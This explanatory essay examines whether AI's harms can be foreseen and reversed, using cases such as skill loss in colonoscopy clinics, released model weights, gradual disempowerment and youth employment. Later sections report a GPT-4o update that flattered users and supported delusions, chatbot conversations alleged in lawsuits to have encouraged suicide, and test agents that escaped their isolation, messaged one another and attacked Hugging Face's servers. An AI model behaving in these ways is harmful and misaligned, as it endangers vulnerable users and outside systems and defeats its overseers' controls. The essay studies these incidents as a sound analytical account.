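A technology's growth can also help its critics. The same article notes that critics of a polluting product often lose at first, but find it easier to win as the pollution spreads and engineers develop cheaper ways to control it. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. The article adds that the damage must not pass a point of sudden collapse while regulators are catching up. A large company is also an obvious target. Internazionale reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and change its products to settle claims that it had deliberately built addictive features into them. Collingridge was right that control becomes expensive, but the political will to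 pay for it may grow at the same time.

### Skills that people stop practising

People who rely on a machine may lose the ability to manage without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. They studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to help them spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5).

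The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 examinations, so a drop this large within three months is surprising. They may have come to expect the software to point things out, and looked less carefully when it was off. But this was an observational study, and something else may have changed when the clinics introduced AI. The clinics performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, nearly three-quarters more than in the first, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before. Such software usually raises detection in trials, so this suggests that the patients or the workload had changed, although a loss of skill that the software only partly offset would produce the same result.

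The study also didn't measure how quickly the doctors would recover their skills if they stopped using AI. If a few weeks' practice would be enough, the loss is easy to undo. It becomes much more serious once the people who had the skill have retired without teaching it to anyone. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a nuclear warhead material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last produced years before. Most of the staff who knew how to make it had left, and they had kept few records. Relearning the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars, partly because the material had depended on an impurity in one of its ingredients, which the original makers had not known was essential. A hospital that wanted to stop using AI after thirty years might likewise have nobody who could do the work without it, even if the equipment were easy to switch off.

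### Hosted and released models

Unlike equipment, knowledge stays with the person who shares it. A country can dismantle its nuclear weapons, as South Africa did around 1990, but it cannot make its physicists forget how they built them. Whether an AI system is as hard to take back depends largely on how its developer deploys it.

A trained AI model is mostly a computer file of billions of numbers, called weights. A company can host the model by keeping this file on computers it controls and sending users only the answers to their requests. If the company discovers a harm, it can change the model for everyone at once or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Users may object, and businesses that rely on the model may suffer, but the company faces no technical obstacle.

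A company can also release a model's weights for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads them has a complete copy, and can run it without the company's help or knowledge, alter it, and pass it on. The company can remove the file from its own website, but this does not affect the copies. In 2024, Runway took down its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, and other people posted the model again. The company also cannot force users to install a correction. Someone who has removed a model's safeguards, which takes little money or skill compared with training it, has no reason to put them back.

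A released model may still become less harmful with time. Large models need expensive computers, better models replace them, and a government could forbid businesses to use one. These factors might greatly reduce ordinary use, but they would not stop a determined person with a copy on a hard drive. The impossibility of recalling a released model also benefits users who depend on it, because no company can take it away from them.

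A developer keeps control of a hosted model only if the computers that hold its weights are secure. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Withdrawing a hosted model also doesn't undo its effects on the people who have used it. It would not give a doctor back a lost skill or restore a job that a firm had reorganised around the model. By then, a competitor might also be offering something similar.

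## What would human-level ability change?

CFCs, leaded petrol and social media support premises 1 to 3 to varying degrees, but none of them could do a person's job. Premise 4 is that human-level AI would be more general and more complex than such technologies. That difference matters only if it would make AI's effects harder to foresee or undo. Five properties might have this result: use in every sector at once, interaction between systems, speed, training that leaves us not knowing how the systems work, and the ability to do research.

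### Use in every sector at once

A new drug mainly affects medicine, but a system that could do most intellectual work might enter hospitals, courts, schools and banks within a few years of one another. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of a long essay against building such systems, lists twelve disruptions that could follow, including mass unemployment and an arms race in AI weapons. Since people have already thought of these, surprises are more likely to come from combinations, and there are 66 possible pairs. For example, workers replaced by machines often retrain at colleges funded by other people's taxes. If AI changed every occupation in the same decade, nobody would know what to retrain for, and there might be less tax revenue to pay the teachers.

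Sectors that share a technology can also fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security software company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost their systems on the same day. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

The best reason for doubt is electricity, which also reached every sector. AI Impacts points out that stopping the world's electricity production would have enormous effects, yet nobody thinks electricity producers threaten humanity. Sectors may also adopt AI at different times. A law firm can start using a system months after its release, while a hospital may need years to approve it, so the hospital can learn from the law firm's mistakes. But electricity doesn't show that people could remove a technology this widespread. Its harms have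 been small compared with its benefits, so people have never had to try.

### Systems that respond to one another

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.270589 times its rival's, presumably because the seller had no copy and planned to buy one from the competitor if an order came in. Each rule made sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 in every round, which would take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds. The actual price reached $23.7 million before one seller lowered it.

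Testing either program alone would have revealed nothing wrong. Human-level systems would interact in far more ways than two pricing rules can, including by negotiating, bidding and arguing, and most of these interactions would be between systems from different companies.

AI systems might also keep one another in check, though AI Impacts accepts that it is unclear whether they would make competition more or less harmful overall. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is fairly hopeful in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on his blog, Windows on Theory. He argues that when current models go wrong, they usually do so in ways related to the task, such as following the letter of an instruction and ignoring its purpose. If so, a model that monitors another is unlikely to conspire with it, and adding more monitors will catch more failures. He does not rule out that more capable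 models will collude, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on another company during a test. Unlike people who study social media, developers can run thousands of copies of a system together before they release it, though this will not show how other companies' systems, or the public, will respond.

### Speed

Suppose a product's harm takes five years of use to show and a government takes another five to act. If the product starts with 1,000 users and that number doubles every year, about a million people will be using it when the government acts. Doubling every six months would bring that to about a billion.

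Software can spread this quickly because it is cheap to copy, and a system that works many times faster than people could also change its behavior again before they have understood the last change. AI Impacts describes the extreme case, in which events move too fast for people to make any real choice about them. Windows on Theory raises a more immediate concern, that in the United States, Congress and the courts have adapted to AI more slowly than the executive branch they are supposed to restrain. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies setting the pace of AI development, wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that slowing the technology down would probably be good if it were possible, but that without a coordinated global slowdown, development would continue at "breakneck" speed.

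The best objection is that people could use AI to find problems faster too, but this only helps when the evidence already exists. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear regulator received more safety reports than it could analyse. A present-day language model could have read a year's worth in an afternoon, and might have noticed the mistake at Davis-Besse. But mesothelioma takes decades to appear after exposure to asbestos, and researchers cannot learn how a childhood with AI tutors affects adults until those children grow up.

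### A mechanism that nobody designed

Engineers who design a bridge can calculate whether it will hold a lorry heavier than any that has crossed it, because they know how the bridge carries weight. Developers of present-day AI lack this kind of knowledge. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well on examples, then test it on more examples. If the system is used in a situation unlike any of these, they have no reliable way to predict what it will do. This is the basis of the "powerful black boxes" argument from AI Impacts. Keep The Future Human adds that building a new aircraft requires engineers to understand flight better, whereas a company can build a more capable AI system without understanding it any better than the last one.

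The first of AI Impacts' two counterarguments is that people have often used things they did not understand, especially living things. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was alive, and doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. But bakers could rely on yeast because it behaved much the same from one century to the next. AI companies replace their models every few months, so users have little time to learn how each one behaves.

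The other counterargument is that unwanted behaviour need not be severe enough to threaten humanity. This is a good reply to the claim that AI could cause extinction, but the argument from unforeseen effects doesn't depend on harms that large, or on our not knowing how the AI works. Not knowing mainly adds surprises from the AI itself to those that come from how people use it.

### Research that speeds itself up

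A human-level system could do scientific research, and so bring other technologies sooner. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests that human-level AI might bring a series of transformative changes across science and technology, rather than a single one. If research produced new technologies ten times faster, and the same share of them did lasting harm, harms like those of CFCs would occur ten times as often, and the same parliaments and courts would have to deal with them.

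AI systems that can do research might help to build better AI systems. If the first doubling of ability took a year, and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. No real process grows like this for long, and Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow it down well before then, but they say nobody knows when. Even if AI does not speed up its own development, they estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls to a quarter of its previous level every year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion now would cost about $15,000 in eight years, and far more people could afford to do it.

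Discoveries need further work before they become widely used technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, Arvind Narayanan (2026) notes that clinical trials of a new treatment often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, however quickly someone invents it. If governments kept requiring such tests, AI would increase the number of inventions waiting to be tested rather than the number in use without testing, but it would also create pressure to shorten the tests. Faster research could also reveal harms and find remedies earlier. Scientists discovered the danger of CFCs, for example, and chemists found replacements for them.

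### When institutions no longer need people

These five properties would mostly make familiar problems worse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a problem that earlier technologies did not create. They argue that AI could take away people's means of correcting mistakes, even if no system tried to seize power and every system did what its user asked. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

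- Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
- They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot run without people's labour and cooperation.
- If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and those that keep people on will lose to those that do not.
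- Institutions will then have less reason to serve people, who will have fewer ways to make them.
- Each institution influences the others, so trouble in one will spread.
- People may eventually be unable to change course, or even to secure what they need to live.

In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Firms therefore need people both as workers and as customers. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would people's influence as customers unless governments redistributed the profits. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen in a booming economy. People might be richer than they are now and still have less and less say in what the economy produces.

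Governments need people too. They collect taxes from workers, and even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could do the work that produces tax revenue, and it could operate the weapons. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue. The rulers of such states can pay for an army and buy the loyalty of important people without asking much of their citizens, and they tend to listen to those citizens less.

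Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would only move the problem. Citizens who lived on state payments would depend entirely on the goodwill of a government that, by then, would no longer need their taxes.

If this argument is right, it affects premise 3 more than any of the five properties does. Voters, strikers, campaigners and customers helped end or limit the harms of earlier technologies. A technology that weakened all of them would make its own harms harder to undo, along with harms from other sources.

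Oil states are weaker evidence than they seem, though. Norway has earned a lot of money from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Pensioners do little paid work in any rich democracy, yet politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. Windows on Theory argues that as long as democracy survives, governments will have to respond if AI causes hardship to most voters, and that American voters of both parties already dislike AI. The main question is whether voters would still have power if most officials, judges and soldiers were no longer human. The example of pensioners doesn't answer this, because the officials who count their votes and the police who enforce the result are still people. The danger Kulveit and colleagues describe is real, but it requires AI to replace the people who run the state and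 enforce its laws, as well as office workers.

### Many small harms

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises a related distinction, proposed by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when an AI system suddenly seizes control. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from less severe harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption. These harms wear down a society's ability to recover until a shock it would once have survived makes it collapse.

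Small harms might matter a lot in combination. Suppose a country has four independent safeguards against a crisis, and each has a 10% chance of failing. All four will fail together once in 10,000 crises. If a series of minor harms raises each chance to 30%, all four will fail about once in 123. Tripling each safeguard's chance of failure therefore makes the disaster 81 times as likely. In practice the safeguards would not be independent, and one failure would probably make the others more likely.

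Such a process offers no clear moment to stop. Each harm may be small enough to accept, and no single company is responsible for the total. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of managing this kind of risk would have to happen where society adopts AI, rather than where companies build it. In Windows on Theory, Barak calls the general case, a bad outcome without any one cause, a "hot mess". He guesses that if human-level AI turns out badly, this is how it will happen.

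### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds both of these gradual scenarios implausible as they stand because they include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. In his view, Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and his colleagues, treats the public as onlookers, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites broke the machines that threatened their trade. Twenty years later, farm workers attacked threshing machines. People who lose work to AI will often be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also thinks a single "global and permanent" loss of influence is unlikely because countries will differ. The European Union has strong worker protections, China's government controls both companies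 and public debate, and the United States has mostly left AI companies alone.

He is right that people would probably resist, but resistance needs leverage, which Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, who failed to stop the machines. In 2023 American screenwriters struck for almost five months and won limits on studios' use of AI, because the studios still needed writers. This suggests that people can resist effectively early on but find it much harder later, as in the Collingridge dilemma.

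Jedlička is not much comforted by the prospect of resistance either. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause a major social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. This upheaval might stop the technology, or a government might suppress the protest and fix the country's course for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, judging risks only from those who survived them. Societies have often corrected their course, but this does not guarantee that they will do so with machines cleverer than humans.

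### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case against premise 4 in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform work, but only as fast as institutions change, over decades. They think this pace will give people time to notice problems and adapt.

Narayanan divides the process into four stages: developers improve a model's abilities, companies turn the model into products, individuals start using them, and organisations, laws and professions adapt. The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners first used electricity only to replace the steam engine, which brought little benefit. They took about 40 years to learn to put power wherever they needed it, rearrange the whole building and train workers differently. He thinks the last stage has hardly begun for AI, even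 in software companies.

Unreliability also limits how much work firms can hand over to AI. If a system always succeeds at the same 70% of its tasks, a firm can give it those and keep the rest for staff, but if its failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan and his colleagues tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen sharply but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Demand can also grow as work gets cheaper. Translation software was almost as good as people nearly a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed about the same.

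Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that harm occurs when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory builds it. Governments, firms and users can intervene at many steps between the laboratory and society. Even a system that improved itself would have to wait for customers, regulators and courts.

They agree that the effects will be hard to foresee. They call unpredictable social effects "a hallmark of powerful technologies" and cite the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay about the following five years was impressively accurate about AI systems' abilities but mostly wrong about their effects on society. So they accept most of premise 1 but dispute the claim that people will discover the harms too late.

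Slow adoption does not guarantee that problems are corrected early. Asbestos spread over decades, and Britain took a century to ban it. Slow adoption helps only if people use the time to find and fix problems before the technology is everywhere and hard to remove. Some AI products may also spread quickly because people can use them without changing much else first. Factories had to be rearranged to benefit from electricity, but a teenager can start talking to a chatbot the same evening. Facebook also spread through Myanmar in only a few years.

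The comparison with electricity may also fail for human-level AI. Electric motors could not redesign the factory, whereas a system able to do the full range of intellectual work could help plan the reorganisation, write the training manuals and do the jobs in between. Narayanan says his framework applies unless some discontinuity, such as rapid self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past. He doubts that any laboratory achievement would have that effect overnight.

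Evidence now counts against some of the pair's narrower claims. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not clearly against one's interests, so this does not directly refute that prediction. Narayanan also said in July that language models seemed nowhere near making the great leaps of scientific creativity. Genewein and colleagues list mathematical results that AI systems have produced, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow. But computers can check many proofs, and Narayanan had expected AI to do best where answers can be verified.

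### Adoption in 2026

Figures on adoption mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor, except inside AI companies. In his slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cited survey figures from 2024 showing that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. More recent figures come from a US Census Bureau survey, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis described in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, and from Anthropic's own reports about its model Claude.

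| Measure | Earlier | 2026 | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms using AI | 18% | 22%, eight months later | US Census Bureau |
| Companies with revenue above $1 billion expanding their use of AI agents | 27% in 2025 | 40% | McKinsey, by survey |
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on profits | 37% in 2025 | 37% | McKinsey, by survey |
| Anthropic's new code that Claude wrote | A few per cent before February 2025 | Over 80% in May | Anthropic |
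| Anthropic's AI research work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February | 26% in August | Anthropic |

A rise of four percentage points in eight months is quick for a new technology, but at that pace AI would take more than four years to reach half of American firms. Anthropic's research figure rose much faster, but it covers work done under human supervision and rated by Anthropic's own models. The company also benefits from appearing to be ahead, although it published the figure as part of an effort to measure how fast AI is developing.

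Independent evidence suggests that such numbers overstate how much AI increases the work organisations finish. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In *at a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as evidence that agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research". However, two papers are a very small sample, and companies have since released stronger models.

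Judging by these figures, most institutions still seem to have time to notice problems. They may have less time for problems that begin in AI research, where developers are the first users of what they build and need nobody else's permission to adopt it.

### How close human-level AI is

Estimates of when AI will reach human-level ability differ by decades. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In July, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032, under a definition that includes some physical skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for forecasters with strong records, assuming such a system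 arrives this century. Its demanding definition requires a system to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to count. A system could take over AI research years before it could replace most lawyers and accountants, so Clark and the experts could both be right. The institute itself says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. METR estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. Its estimate for a model that Anthropic released to a limited group in 2026 is at least 16 hours, close to the longest task length that METR's tests can measure reliably.

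## What unplanned effects have AI systems already had?

Human-level AI does not exist yet, but less capable systems have already had effects their makers did not plan. Four cases are well documented: a chatbot that began to flatter its users, people who came to rely on chatbots or became more distressed while using them, a shortage of jobs for young workers, and AI systems that attacked real companies during tests. In each case, it matters whether anyone had predicted the effect, who noticed it, how long that took, and whether anyone undid it.

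### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model praised almost any idea users proposed, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it even supported delusions. OpenAI admitted a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model had also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

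OpenAI trains such a model by having it write answers to many prompts, scoring the answers in several ways, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Other changes affected the model's memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the effect of its main score, which had been limiting the flattery.

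OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour gave good results, but none of them measured flattery.
- Safety tests looked mainly for ways in which malicious users could do harm with the model.
- Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but nobody named flattery as the problem.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.

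OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. A larger trial would probably not have helped. The earlier calculation about rare harms assumed that anyone who saw a harm would recognise it, but people often enjoy flattery, so adding more users would have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

The problem was already well known. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, had reported that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, and that training on people's preferences can make models more flattering. OpenAI had published rules against sycophancy in its models, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025) while the update was still in use. OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

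Users noticed the problem almost immediately. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and by Sunday had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI could act this fast because it hosted the model, still had the old version, and could easily see the fault in ordinary conversations. It could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

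### Users in distress

The restored version was still GPT-4o, and some people had come to depend on it. OpenAI wrote in its account of the update that many people were now using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less often a year earlier.

Researchers have warned since the 1970s that chatbots could encourage delusions. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a simple program called ELIZA that imitated a therapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. It disturbed him how readily people confided in it, and he warned in a 1976 book that even brief use could produce delusional thinking in normal people. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. OpenAI's own safety assessment of GPT-4o, published in August 2024, discussed emotional reliance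 as a risk, but in May 2025 the company's pre-release checks still did not include research on it. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

OpenAI's announcement *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentage of users who showed signs of trouble in a given week. By then ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, according to a statement by OpenAI's chief executive cited in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The last column applies OpenAI's percentages to that figure.

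| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | About 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | About 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would overstate the total. The estimates are also uncertain, because rare conditions are hard to detect. If 10 of 10,000 users are in crisis, a program that flags nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 109 people, about 100 of whom are not in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its figures may change a good deal as its methods improve.

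The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About one adult in twenty in the United States reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so among 800 million people many will be in crisis in any week, whatever software they use. ChatGPT may help some of them and harm others. Of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent, it would harm 12,000 if it made matters worse for one in a hundred, and help 24,000 if it helped one in fifty. We cannot tell from OpenAI's figures which is closer to the truth. The attachment to ChatGPT in the last row does depend on using it, though not every attachment is harmful.

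OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve the model's answers. It estimates that answers falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common, depending on the type of conversation. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. These are large improvements if they are accurate, but OpenAI chose the standards and published the results itself. A 65% reduction also leaves about a third of the bad answers. OpenAI had already admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems sometimes failed in sensitive situations, and it listed long conversations among the things it needed to fix. Testing a model with one question at a time would miss a failure that develops over weeks of conversation.

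The most serious allegations are in lawsuits. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes several later cases, including one over a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and then himself. More suits followed in October 2026. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports three, one over the death of a 15-year-old boy who had no history of mental illness and two by people who say that months of talking to ChatGPT made them psychotic. Eight American states also sued. According to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), the parents of a 31-year-old woman sued on 27 October, alleging that GPT-4o had advised her to stop taking her epilepsy drugs and to hide this from her doctors.

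These complaints give one side's account, and their strength varies. In one case a man says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death and blames it in part on "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, among other kinds of misuse. That claim is hard to accept in general terms, because OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it tested how its models answered questions about suicide, so it had foreseen that people would raise the subject. It may not have foreseen months of conversation with one vulnerable teenager. It is harder to judge whether ChatGPT caused any particular death, because the people who died may have had other troubles that their chat records do not show.

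OpenAI also found it hard to withdraw GPT-4o. When it replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend or a confidant, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Users protested again in January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT. The company said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which would be several hundred thousand people. According to Black Enterprise, OpenAI removed it on 13 February, almost ten months after the flattering update and the day after the woman with epilepsy died.

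The protests are a mild form of entrenchment, because no hospital or payroll depended on GPT-4o and OpenAI had newer models to offer. But GPT-4o may have been harming some of the people who most wanted to keep it, and losing it suddenly might have harmed them too. OpenAI has since partly corrected the problem by withdrawing the model and changing how its successors respond, although it cannot reverse the deaths if ChatGPT did contribute to them.

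### Fewer jobs for young workers

A company that withdraws a model cannot undo what thousands of employers have done with the technology. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied the payroll records of several million American workers from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model might do. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

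Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from employers not hiring young people, rather than dismissing them, and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where AI mainly helped people do their own work, employment was flat or rising.

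The 19% figure is a gap between young workers' employment in exposed and less exposed jobs, so it counts young people twice if they fail to find exposed jobs and take less exposed ones. It does not mean that a fifth of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs. Suppose there are 100 young workers in each kind of job, and ten who would have worked in exposed jobs take the other kind. The numbers become 90 and 110, an 18% gap, yet nobody is out of work. Some of this may have happened, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%. But they did worse than every older group, and may have ended up in jobs they did not want.

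Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, because expensive borrowing discourages firms from expanding and the youngest workers depend most on new hiring. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, from 15% in the July 2025 data to 19% in June 2026, and it remained when the researchers allowed for how strongly interest rates affected each occupation.

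Remote work is a plausible rival explanation. Many jobs that people can do from home consist of writing, coding or handling information, which language models also do well. New employees need training, which is harder to give from a distance, so firms that moved to remote work might prefer people who already know the job. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested this using data on remote work by occupation, some of it from Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, and the gap persisted. They add that remote work would not naturally explain why the decline is both steepest where AI replaces tasks and concentrated among the young. The first part of that argument seems stronger, because remote work could well hurt beginners most.

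Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge other weaknesses in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. They can't tell whether this points to a different cause or whether AI does best at what people learn in college. Jobs more and less exposed to AI had also begun to diverge at times before ChatGPT existed. The gap is larger in their payroll data, which over-represents big firms, than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

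SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford where Brynjolfsson is a fellow, says that other researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. That date slightly weakens the AI explanation, since ChatGPT was not released until the last weeks of that year. AI has probably contributed to the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

People had predicted for decades that AI would take jobs, but early evidence suggested that beginners would gain from it. In a 2023 study, Brynjolfsson and two other economists looked at a company that gave its customer service staff an AI assistant. The least experienced workers improved most, resolving about a third more problems per hour. Because the study covered one company, it could not show whether other firms then hired fewer people. In August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, economists first documented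 a decline in hiring, which they could detect only because they had access to monthly payroll records. If AI is causing the decline, the effect is society-wide.

So far nobody has closed the gap. Even if employers started hiring again next year, that would not fully make up for the lost time. Canadian graduates who entered the labour market during recessions earned less than others for about ten years. Firms that stop training beginners will also have fewer experienced staff later. This may be harder to repair than the loss of skill that researchers suspected in Polish colonoscopy clinics, because those doctors had already learned the skill once.

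### Tests that reached other companies

The argument relies on deployment to produce society-wide effects, but in 2026 AI systems harmed outsiders while their developers were still testing them. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on a computer, such as running programs or searching for files. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, using difficult exercises and with some of the usual safeguards switched off. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and, in most cases, from one another.

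OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents taking a test found ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some may have had no solution, but the agents rarely gave up, and they began looking for answers on other companies' computers. Most already had the secret code they had to find, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they believed the test would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

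According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could run their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own network.

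Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had discovered the attack earlier that week, closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen passwords and keys. It had used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the attack the next day. According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was to blame when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

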